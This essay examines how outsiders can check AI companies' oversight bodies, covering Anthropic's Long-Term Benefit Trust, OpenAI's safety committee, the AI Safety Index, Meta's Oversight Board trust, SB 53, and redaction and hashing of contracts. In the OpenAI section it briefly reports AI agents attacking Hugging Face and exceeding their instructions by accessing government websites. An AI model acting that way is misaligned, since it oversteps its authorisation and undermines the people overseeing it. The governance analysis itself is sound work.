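An auditor who read OpenAI's bylaws the day before the dismissal could have correctly reported that the board could remove the chief executive and that investors could not prevent it. Within a week, it was clear that this power did not give the board control of the company. To foresee that, the auditor would also have needed to ask about matters that no clause covers, such as whether the directors had chosen a successor whom the staff would accept, whether they could explain their reasons in public, where employees could go if they left, and who could cut off the company's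 computing power. Answering these questions requires judgement, but an auditor can collect evidence on all of them, for instance by asking trustees what they would do the day after replacing a chief executive.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, argued in an article quoted by TIME that AI companies' promises to regulate themselves are unenforceable without outside supervision, especially with so much profit at stake. The crisis alone supports a narrower claim, that a board can fail when staff and investors unite against it. Dario Amodei told TIME that the episode made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made a similar crisis much less likely. That is reassuring to anyone who thinks OpenAI's board acted rashly, but checks that make a sudden dismissal difficult also hinder a justified one.

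### The Trust's appointments and vacancies

Nobody has publicly tested Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in this way, so the best evidence of its conduct is its record of appointments. The schedule in the table comes from Anthropic's general counsel and the incorporation papers that TIME reviewed in May 2024.

| Date | Directors the Trust could elect | Directors in office whom it had elected | What happened |
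|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 | The Trust elects Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 | The second seat becomes available |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 | The Trust gains the right to elect a majority |
| May 2025 | A majority | 2 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins |
| February 2026 | A majority | 3 | Chris Liddell joins, probably as the Trust's choice |
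| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 | Vas Narasimhan joins |
| May 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Kreps resigns |
| 7 October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Kreps's seat is still empty |

The Trust took about ten months to fill its second seat. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but its directors did not form one until 17 months later, and that majority lasted less than seven weeks. For at least the next four months, the board was evenly split between the Trust's directors and the stockholders', with Dario Amodei entitled to break ties. The summary "the Trust can elect a majority of the board" was accurate throughout this period, but for most of it the Trust's directors were not a majority.

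Anthropic could reply that a right to elect directors is not a deadline, and that a good director is worth waiting a few extra months for. The board may also have had no empty seat. After Hastings joined, its five members included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, all three elected by stockholders, according to loops. The Trust could then have reached a majority only if one of them left or the board grew. Minutes might show whether the trustees asked for their third seat and agreed to wait, or never asked, which would matter in judging their conduct.

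Anthropic has said more about the people than about the timing. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, who praises Hastings's leadership and philanthropy but does not mention the wait. For Kreps's departure, loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest.

Outsiders also had to work out which directors the Trust had chosen. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that this implied four of the seven seats, but the company had publicly attributed only three appointments to the Trust, leaving the fourth director unidentified. Months later, loops concluded by elimination that it was Liddell.

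The Trust has had vacancies of its own. Anthropic designed it for five trustees, but it has had fewer for most of its existence.

| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zachary Robinson, Neil Buddy Shah | – | 5 |
| December 2023 | – | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | – | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | – | 4 |
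| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | – | 4 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | Probably Cuéllar, at some point since July | 4 |

Most of the departures have ordinary explanations. Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, and both praised the company's commitment to its mission.

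The last change is less clear. In July, Anthropic had four trustees and planned to add a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But when Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, he filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. A trustee must have left in between, probably Cuéllar, since the article lists the other trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. It gives neither a date nor a reason for the departure.

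For about 14 months from April 2024, the Trust had three members. Its right to elect directors grew from one seat to three during that period, so its membership was smallest when it had the most new work. This shortage could explain the delays even if management applied no pressure. It would still be a weakness, because an understaffed body may also be slow to act in a crisis.

The record shows that the Trust elects directors and that those directors are prominent people with careers outside Anthropic. But there is no public case of the Trust removing a director or choosing one whom management opposed. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and leadership on critical decisions about AI's risks, but a list of appointments doesn't show whether that advice was good or whether anyone took it.

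### OpenAI's safety committee in 2026

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, the company reorganised it as an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter. OpenAI then disclosed that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. It was unusual for the company to confirm that the committee had examined a particular release, though a review may not change anything.

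Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether it had ever blocked a release (UNB). He later testified that the committee had formally asked to delay two models, which is the clearest public evidence that it uses its powers. An outsider would want to know which models they were, how long the delays lasted and what would have happened if management had refused.

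OpenAI made several decisions in August and September 2026 in which such a committee might be expected to take part.

| Date | Decision | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence of the Astra model's hacking ability |
| 28 August | It restarts the largest run | New safety and security requirements are in place |
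| 1 September | It judges Astra's safeguards good enough for release | The company's assessment under its Preparedness Framework |
| Late September | It pauses training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites |
| 28 September | It holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about security |

The public explanations barely mention the committee. Altman presented the August pause as a step the company took, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a long account of why the company restarted training and considered Astra safe to release, does not mention the committee. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)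 attributes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to worried researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This silence leaves the committee's role unclear. It might have demanded that OpenAI shelve the model, then left management to announce the decision. It might instead have endorsed a plan that Jain's team had already made, or learned of the plan afterwards. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, so its work should cover training as well as releases. But this broad remit does not show that it took part in any particular decision.

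Accounts of who makes the final decision also differ. According to a TechCrunch report carried by InternetUA, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, while Stokel-Walker writes that the ultimate decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. Both can be right if management decides first and the committee can then stop the release. In that case, outsiders can infer from a release only that the committee did not stop it, and they cannot tell whether or how closely it reviewed the evidence.

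Minutes and the papers attached to them could settle several questions:

- When did the committee learn about the attack on Hugging Face, and from whom?
- Did it review the new security requirements before the largest training run restarted on 28 August?
- Did it approve Astra's release, and did any member vote against it?
- Did it ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before management had decided to do so?

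By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, had just joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra on the planned date, but not whether or how the committee was involved.

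The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. In an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the decision to hold back the model a good one, but she questioned whether the public could trust any of the leading companies when a competitor is close behind. Even a sincere voluntary pause doesn't test how well an oversight body works when management wants to go ahead, which is when oversight matters most.

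### Forty decisions and no breach

An auditor with access to internal records can test conduct directly, usually by checking a sample. Suppose Northlake AI, the invented company with a weak safety trust, requires a committee's approval before every release and logs each decision. The auditor picks 40 decisions at random, compares them with the committee's papers and finds no breach.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Northlake always follows the rule. Let *p* be the true share of decisions that broke it. Each decision drawn is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all 40 are clean with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

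| True breach rate | Probability that all 40 are clean |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 7.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

By convention, an auditor working at 95% confidence rules out any breach rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%. In a log of 400 decisions, 27 breaches would still be compatible with the auditor's result. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the limit, which is 7.5% here. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 clean decisions.

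The formula assumes that the log is much longer than the sample. If Northlake had made only 60 release decisions and a sample of 40 contained no breaches, the auditor could conclude with the same confidence that there were at most two breaches in total, and could then read the other 20 decisions. Most AI companies make few enough release decisions that an auditor can check all the important ones.

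Sampling is better suited to frequent events. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule under which OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. A company with thousands of alerts would have a recorded time for each, so an auditor could sample a few hundred and check how often staff met the limit.

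The calculation works only if the log is complete, because every decision must have the same chance of being drawn and an unlogged decision has none. Suppose Northlake logged 400 decisions properly, but executives approved another 20 releases by phone without asking the committee. The auditor could read all 400 entries, find no breaches, and still miss the 20 that occurred, which are 4.8% of all 420 decisions. The missing decisions are also unlikely to be typical, since people in a hurry to release a model may skip both the committee and the paperwork.

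The auditor therefore has to check that the log is complete before sampling from it. Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting with evidence from outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and tracing it to the ledger. At Northlake, the auditor could use server records and public announcements to list every model that customers have been able to use, then look for each one in the log. Models used only inside the company are harder to find this way, although records of computing use may reveal them.

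A low breach rate can also hide a serious breach. Seven late signatures in 100 decisions may be a minor problem, but releasing even one dangerous model against the committee's wishes would be serious. Northlake's auditor should check every high-risk decision and randomly sample the rest.

### Grading governance from outside

Public scorecards try to judge companies without any of this access. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern governance and accountability. They relied mainly on public documents and news reports, along with a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges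 even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
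| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. The Future of Life Institute counts a C+ as 2.3 points and appears to round down, so OpenAI lost the C+ it received in the previous edition by falling 0.02 points short. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. The overall grades are averages of the experts' assessments, and each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed on Anthropic's B for governance or were split between an A and a C.

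The experts also graded arrangements that soon changed. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Anthropic had not yet disclosed the founders' special share or the nominating committee's say over the seventh board seat. OpenAI's grade came before the attack on Hugging Face and the training pauses. Neither grade reflects the company's governance in November.

The index has no separate grade for "unknown", so the experts have to decide what to infer from missing information. Their published comments suggest that they often count it against a company. They criticise Z.ai for having no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents", and say it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. This gives companies a reason to publish more. But an F could mean that a company has bad rules,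 has none or hasn't described them. Answering the survey doesn't guarantee a better grade either, since Z.ai answered it and still got an F for governance.

A company with impressive documents may get too much credit, because outsiders can see a written power much more easily than a failure to use it. The index calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The index's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse a 2026 change to the company's safety policy that weakened its pledge to pause development. The experts could compare the old and new policies, but they could not learn from the texts alone whether any trustee had objected. They also want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group. Even if OpenAI changed its rules, outsiders would still need records to learn how often leaders had overridden the group.

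eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, and considers the index more useful for comparing how companies are governed. Even that is generous, since the experts mostly compare what companies have disclosed about their governance. The survey could reduce the problem, but participation has not grown. Five companies took part for the December 2025 edition, as Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced, and five did so again in 2026, when the index covered one more company.

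Scorecards would be more informative if they graded an oversight body's powers and its conduct separately and allowed "unknown" as an answer. OpenAI's committee could then score well for its power to halt a release but get no credit for decisions where outsiders don't know what role it played.

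## What a company could publish so that its oversight can be checked

Outsiders could answer most of the open questions about AI companies' oversight bodies by reading papers the companies already hold. Some would be easy to publish, because lawyers would only have to remove a few prices and addresses. Others would reveal disagreements that managers would rather keep private. The table ranks seven disclosures by their likely burden on a company, including expense, embarrassment and security risks, though companies could reasonably disagree about the order.

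| Disclosure | Question it answers | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts of the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts | Does the power exist, and can others remove it? | Removing prices and personal details |
| Log of amendments | Has anyone weakened the body since the company announced it? | Attention to every change |
| Plain table of powers and override clauses | Who can overrule the body, and by what vote? | Lawyers' time; liability for mistakes |
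| Trustees' terms, pay and conflicts of interest | Do the trustees depend on the people they check? | Some loss of privacy |
| The body's right to information | Can it learn of a problem before management acts? | Showing what management may withhold |
| Annual report by the body itself | Is it active, and has management refused it anything? | Losing control of the message |
| Record of safety decisions put to the body | Does it use its powers, and does management listen? | Security risks; less candid papers |

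A company should publish related contracts along with its main governance document, because a private contract can override a public document. BDO's *Oversight Board Terms of Reference* (2026) is the mandate of the British accounting firm's most senior governance body, but the firm's Members' Agreement overrides it wherever the two conflict. Someone who has read only the mandate cannot know whether they conflict.

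A log of amendments should give the date of each change, the old and new wording, who agreed to it and why. Wright State University does the simplest part of this by keeping five dated versions of its trustees' bylaws online, going back to 2018. If Anthropic had kept a similar log and published entries promptly, outsiders would have learned about the founders' special share before the press found out.

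The table of powers should list every power with its clause number, the people who can amend or bypass it, the vote they need and the share of votes they now hold. Without such a table, even careful journalists can struggle to describe these powers accurately. Four days before Anthropic published its registration statement, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as able to block important decisions. But the prospectus, as NDTV Profit summarises it, gives the Trust power over directors and generally no vote on other stockholder matters. The Journal may have meant that the Trust could block decisions through its directors, but readers had no official list to check.

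For each trustee, the company should disclose the pay, when the term ends, who decides on renewal, and any conflict of interest that led the trustee to recuse themselves from a decision. It can leave out home addresses and most details of family finances. It should also publish the clause on the oversight body's right to information with all its exceptions, since a right to "any information" means little if management may withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

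The annual report is useful only if the oversight body writes it, because managers who edit it can remove their own disputes with the body. It should cover meetings, vacancies, refused requests and rejected advice. The Oversight Trust, a British body that supervises organisations funded from dormant bank accounts, goes further. Its *Publications* page includes its board's agendas, minutes and annual accounts. The trust also commissions an independent review of each organisation at least every four years. Zvi wrote after reading Anthropic's filing that Anthropic's Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A report listing the safety questions the trustees had raised would help readers decide whether he was right.

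Records of safety decisions are the most sensitive item, but an entry can be short. Northlake AI, the invented company with a weak safety trust, might publish this one a month after a release:

> Management proposed to release Model N4 on 14 March. The safety committee had received the risk assessment nine days earlier and asked for another test of the model's hacking ability. Management ran the test and postponed the release by three weeks. The committee then approved the release by four votes to one.

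A company could publish a log of when its oversight committee received its papers, what the committee asked for and what changed as a result. The log would be of little help to hackers or competitors. A few such entries from OpenAI would reveal which two models its safety committee asked to delay and how management responded.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can publish the trust agreement behind a body meant to check it, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the safety of AI models. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set up a Delaware purpose trust in October 2019 to fund the board and protect its independence. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) is the complete original agreement, apart from blank attachments.

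The trust has a bank as its corporate trustee and between three and eleven individual trustees. It owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which handles the board's operations and its contracts with members. The Oversight Board (2023) has also published an amendment to that company's agreement. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) lists the changes that the trustees made to the trust agreement on 3 August 2023, gives the dates of three earlier amendments and attaches the full revised text. From that text, an outsider can put together the kind of table that a company should provide itself:

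| Action | Who can take it | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint individual trustees | Meta | 6.2.1 |
| End a trustee's service after a term | Meta, with or without cause | 6.2.3 |
| Remove a trustee during a term | The bank, if the other trustees consent; Meta in some cases | 6.2.7 |
| Amend the trust agreement | The trustees, if Meta and the bank consent | 1.5 |
| Amend the board's charter | Most of the trustees, if Meta and most board members consent | 2.4 |
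| Provide more money | Meta, which with minor exceptions has no duty to do so | 1.2, 6.13 |
| Wind up the trust | The trustees, if they find its purpose can no longer be fulfilled | 9 |

Meta cannot revoke the Oversight Board's trust or rewrite the agreement alone, but it chooses the trustees and can decline to keep them, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. The Oversight Board's trustees also have power over the board's members. The managers of Oversight Board LLC need the individual trustees' consent to end a member's contract, but this gives members little protection because the individual trustees are also the managers. The board's charter protects members better because it forbids the trustees to remove anyone over a content decision.

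Comparing the 2019 and 2023 texts also shows that the trustees' terms changed. Most trustees originally had five-year terms. Under the later text, they serve two years and then three-year terms, so a trustee who stayed for nine years would face a decision by Meta three times instead of once. The August 2023 deed does not list this change, so the change must date from one of the three amendments in 2020. The two texts don't show which one, or why Meta and the trustees wanted the change.

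One clause lets Meta remove a trustee mid-term if anyone files a formal complaint with law enforcement in any country accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct. Meta can do this even if the accusation is false.

Readers can also check Facebook's own description of the board. Facebook promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change its bylaws. The trust agreement, signed the following month, makes a sensible exception by giving trustees and managers a veto over any change that relates to their own duties. The 2023 text also has small drafting errors. A sentence on the chair's pay breaks off, and clause 2.4 refers to a section 2.7 that does not exist. Neither error matters much, but a similar one in an override clause could, and outsiders can find such errors only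 if the text is published.

Specialists can also use the documents. An addition to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) records that BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, compared the board's governing documents and internal rulebook with its own human rights recommendations.

### What publication did not settle

The 2019 agreement listed only $100 in property. The real funding came separately. Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019) reported the initial commitment of $130 million. Meta later promised another $150 million, and the Oversight Board explained that the company could not take back money it had contributed. But the agreement leaves further funding almost entirely to Meta, which can ignore any amount the bank recommends in its "sole and absolute discretion".

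Careful readers could therefore have known from the start that Meta might let the money run out. In 2026 Meta seems to have considered withdrawing its funding and abandoning the model, according to a report by the newsletter Platformer, relayed in Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. It then provided $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 it had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, so the new money was less than half of one year's funding under that promise. Outsiders could not tell whether the board would have to shrink, because they did not know how much the trust had in reserve.

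Publishing the trust's accounts would help, but the agreement does not require it. The bank must send Meta monthly financial statements and audited annual ones, which it may publish only with Meta's approval. Trustees also declare to Meta each year that they know of no conflicts of interest beyond those Meta has accepted. The public has no right to see these declarations, which go to the company that the board is supposed to check.

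The board's independence of thought has to be judged by its conduct. CNA reports that the board criticised Meta in April 2025 for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking programme. In October 2026, five months after the new funding, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and by elections in Brazil and elsewhere. This is some evidence that financial dependence has not silenced the board.

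The Oversight Board (2024) also publishes its decisions, a tracker of its recommendations and regular transparency reports. Social Media Today says that Meta has carried out 75% of more than 300 recommendations, which is a good record unless the rest include the most important ones. In its first transparency reports, from October 2021, the board said it had sent Facebook 156 questions about its cases. Facebook answered 130 in full and 12 in part, and declined to answer 14. The board also complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. An AI company's trustees could publish every year how many of their questions the company answered in full, answered in part or declined to answer, without revealing anything about a model.

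### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Californian law that also protects some AI whistleblowers, requires disclosure from companies without waiting for them to volunteer it. Its strictest publication rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things:

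- how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident;
- how they reduce such risks and review their safeguards before a release;
- how they use outside assessors;
- which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework.

A developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outsiders played in them.

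The law allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

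SB 53 does not require a company to publish its trust agreement. A company can meet the governance requirement with its own description of who approves what, and that description can leave out the vote needed to dissolve a trust. But much of the law's method would suit governance documents. It allows redaction only on narrow grounds, few of which could cover an override clause. Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because competitors don't know it, and a competitor gains little from learning that stockholders with two thirds of the votes can abolish Northlake's trust. The 30-day rule would also work well for a log of amendments.

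SB 53's redaction rule would need three changes to work for trust and shareholder agreements. The grounds for redaction would need to cover personal details and other parties' commercial terms, which these agreements contain. A company should keep the unredacted original for at least as long as the agreement is in force, because five years is a short time for an agreement meant to last indefinitely. SB 53 also lets the developer judge whether a redaction is necessary, and a company embarrassed by an override clause is a poor judge of whether the public needs to see it, so no ground should allow a company to redact who can appoint, remove, veto or amend.

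### Redacting a clause

Northlake's founders hold 40% of the votes, and stockholders with two thirds can dissolve its safety trust. Its voting agreement with two investors, who hold another 30%, might contain this clause:

> 4.2 In return for the right to buy 6,000,000 further shares at $41.50 each, Investor A and Investor B shall vote all their shares as the Founders direct, including on any proposal to terminate the Trust Agreement.

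Northlake has a fair reason to hide the price, because the next investor would use it in negotiations. It could publish this:

> 4.2 In return for the right to buy [number] further shares at [price] each, Investor A and Investor B shall vote all their shares as the Founders direct, including on any proposal to terminate the Trust Agreement.
>
> *Removed: two figures. Reason: they would show other investors what Northlake accepted for its shares. They do not affect anyone's voting rights.*

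A reader who also has the trust agreement and the shareholdings can still work out that the founders control 70% of the votes and can dissolve the trust. A less honest version removes about as many words:

> 4.2 In return for the right to buy 6,000,000 further shares at $41.50 each, Investor A and Investor B shall vote all their shares [removed], including on any proposal to terminate the Trust Agreement.
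>
> *Removed: four words. Reason: confidential commercial terms.*

The length of a redaction does not show how important it is. Northlake's redaction removes only four words, "as the Founders direct", but without them the founders appear to have only 40% of the votes, and a reader might guess that the investors had promised to protect the trust. The redacted version also makes Northlake look generous, because it discloses a price that most companies would hide.

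After any redaction, a reader should still be able to tell who can do what, by what vote and under what conditions. Those conditions sometimes include commercial terms. If the investors' duty to follow the founders ended when the share price reached $100, control of the trust would depend on that figure, so Northlake would have to leave it in. An auditor with the unredacted text could check that each stated reason for a redaction was accurate, which a reader of the public version cannot do.

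### Substitutes for a private text

If a company has promised an investor confidentiality and the investor will not waive it, the company can publish a certificate in which an auditor answers a specific question about the unpublished text, or a legal opinion letter on what a clause provides.

With both substitutes, nobody outside the company can be sure a year later that the contract in its files is the one the auditor or lawyer read. The company can fix this at little expense with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a code of 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

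Northlake could use a hash in four steps:

1. It saves the final signed contract as a file and calculates the hash.
2. It publishes the hash, with the date and the contract's title, somewhere that it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper or a regulator's database.
3. It keeps the file private and unaltered.
4. When a court, an auditor or the public later receives the file, anyone who has it can calculate the hash again and compare.

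If the codes match, the file is almost certainly the one Northlake had on the published date. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, or about 10⁷⁷, so the chance that a different file would match by accident is negligible, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches.

A dishonest company could try to prepare two contracts in advance, one strong and one weak, with the same code. How hard this is depends on the method used to compute the code. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older method. Doing this with SHA-256 would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

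A hash can also reveal a document's text if the text is easy to guess. Suppose an outsider has a leaked draft of Northlake's trust agreement that is complete except for the percentage needed to dissolve the trust. If the final file contains only the plain text, the outsider can fill in every whole number from 50 to 100, calculate the 51 hashes and see which matches the published hash. Northlake can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until it releases the agreement.

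The hash doesn't reveal the contract's terms. The hash of an agreement that makes a trust impossible to dissolve looks just as random as the hash of one that lets the founders dissolve it at will. The hash also doesn't prove that anyone signed the contract, that it is still in force or that no side letter contradicts it. Northlake could even publish hashes of several drafts and later produce whichever draft suited it, so each hash needs a label that clearly identifies its document.

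Hashes are therefore most useful when someone has also read the text. If an auditor's certificate states the hash of each contract examined, anyone who later obtains the contracts can confirm that the auditor saw the same ones. Northlake could also hash every clause separately, each with its own random string, and publish all the hashes. It could then release only the amendment clause and prove that the wording had been in the original, without revealing the price clauses.

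### Objections to publishing

A company that raises money by advertising its safety trust is also asking customers, employees and governments to rely on that trust, and they cannot judge it without knowing who can override it. Publishing the veto rights given to earlier investors may, however, lead new investors to negotiate harder. A company may need its investors' permission to publish existing contracts, but it can write that permission into new ones. A company that lists on a stock market has to file many of these documents anyway, so publishing them earlier mostly changes when they become public.

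Publication might also help someone exploit a weakness. Under the Oversight Board's trust agreement, for example, a government that disliked a trustee could arrange for someone to file a complaint, which would give Meta grounds to remove the trustee. This danger is real, but only Meta can use the removal power, and it has known about the clause from the beginning. Keeping an override clause secret generally protects a trust only from people who have no votes.

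The reply is weaker for a listed company, because a hostile investor can read the documents and then buy votes. Even so, repairing the clause is the better answer. Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a security flaw before the person who found it publishes the details, and a company could give itself a similar period to fix an old trust agreement before releasing it. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's 2024 post about Anthropic's Trust proposed paying people to look for flaws in governance documents and testing new designs in organisations where less is at stake. The search for flaws would be hard if only insiders could read the documents.

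A more serious problem is that a company could comply in form only. It could publish an excellent trust agreement, then appoint trustees who are unlikely to object and give them no information. It could also bury a weak clause in 300 pages of contracts and claim to be transparent. The table of powers would make that clause easier to find, but the first five disclosures can all look perfect while the oversight body does nothing. Only the annual report and the record of decisions address this, and companies have the most reason to resist publishing those two.

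The strongest objection to publication is that people write less frankly when they expect the public to read their words. A manager might describe a danger by phone instead of in a memo, or avoid asking the safety committee a question whose answer would look bad in the record. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared discussions before and after the decision and found that members prepared more carefully but also conformed more. The paper's measure of influence suggested that the benefit was greater than the harm.

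The balance might be worse at an AI company than at a central bank, because AI executives have competitors and can be sued over what they write. A company can reduce the harm by publishing decisions but not discussions. Northlake's entry on Model N4 gives the votes and the delay without quoting anyone, and an auditor could check it against minutes that stay private. A five-year wait before publication, like the Federal Reserve's, would be too long because the model would probably be obsolete by then, but a few months would be enough for the company to fix most of the problems the committee had found.
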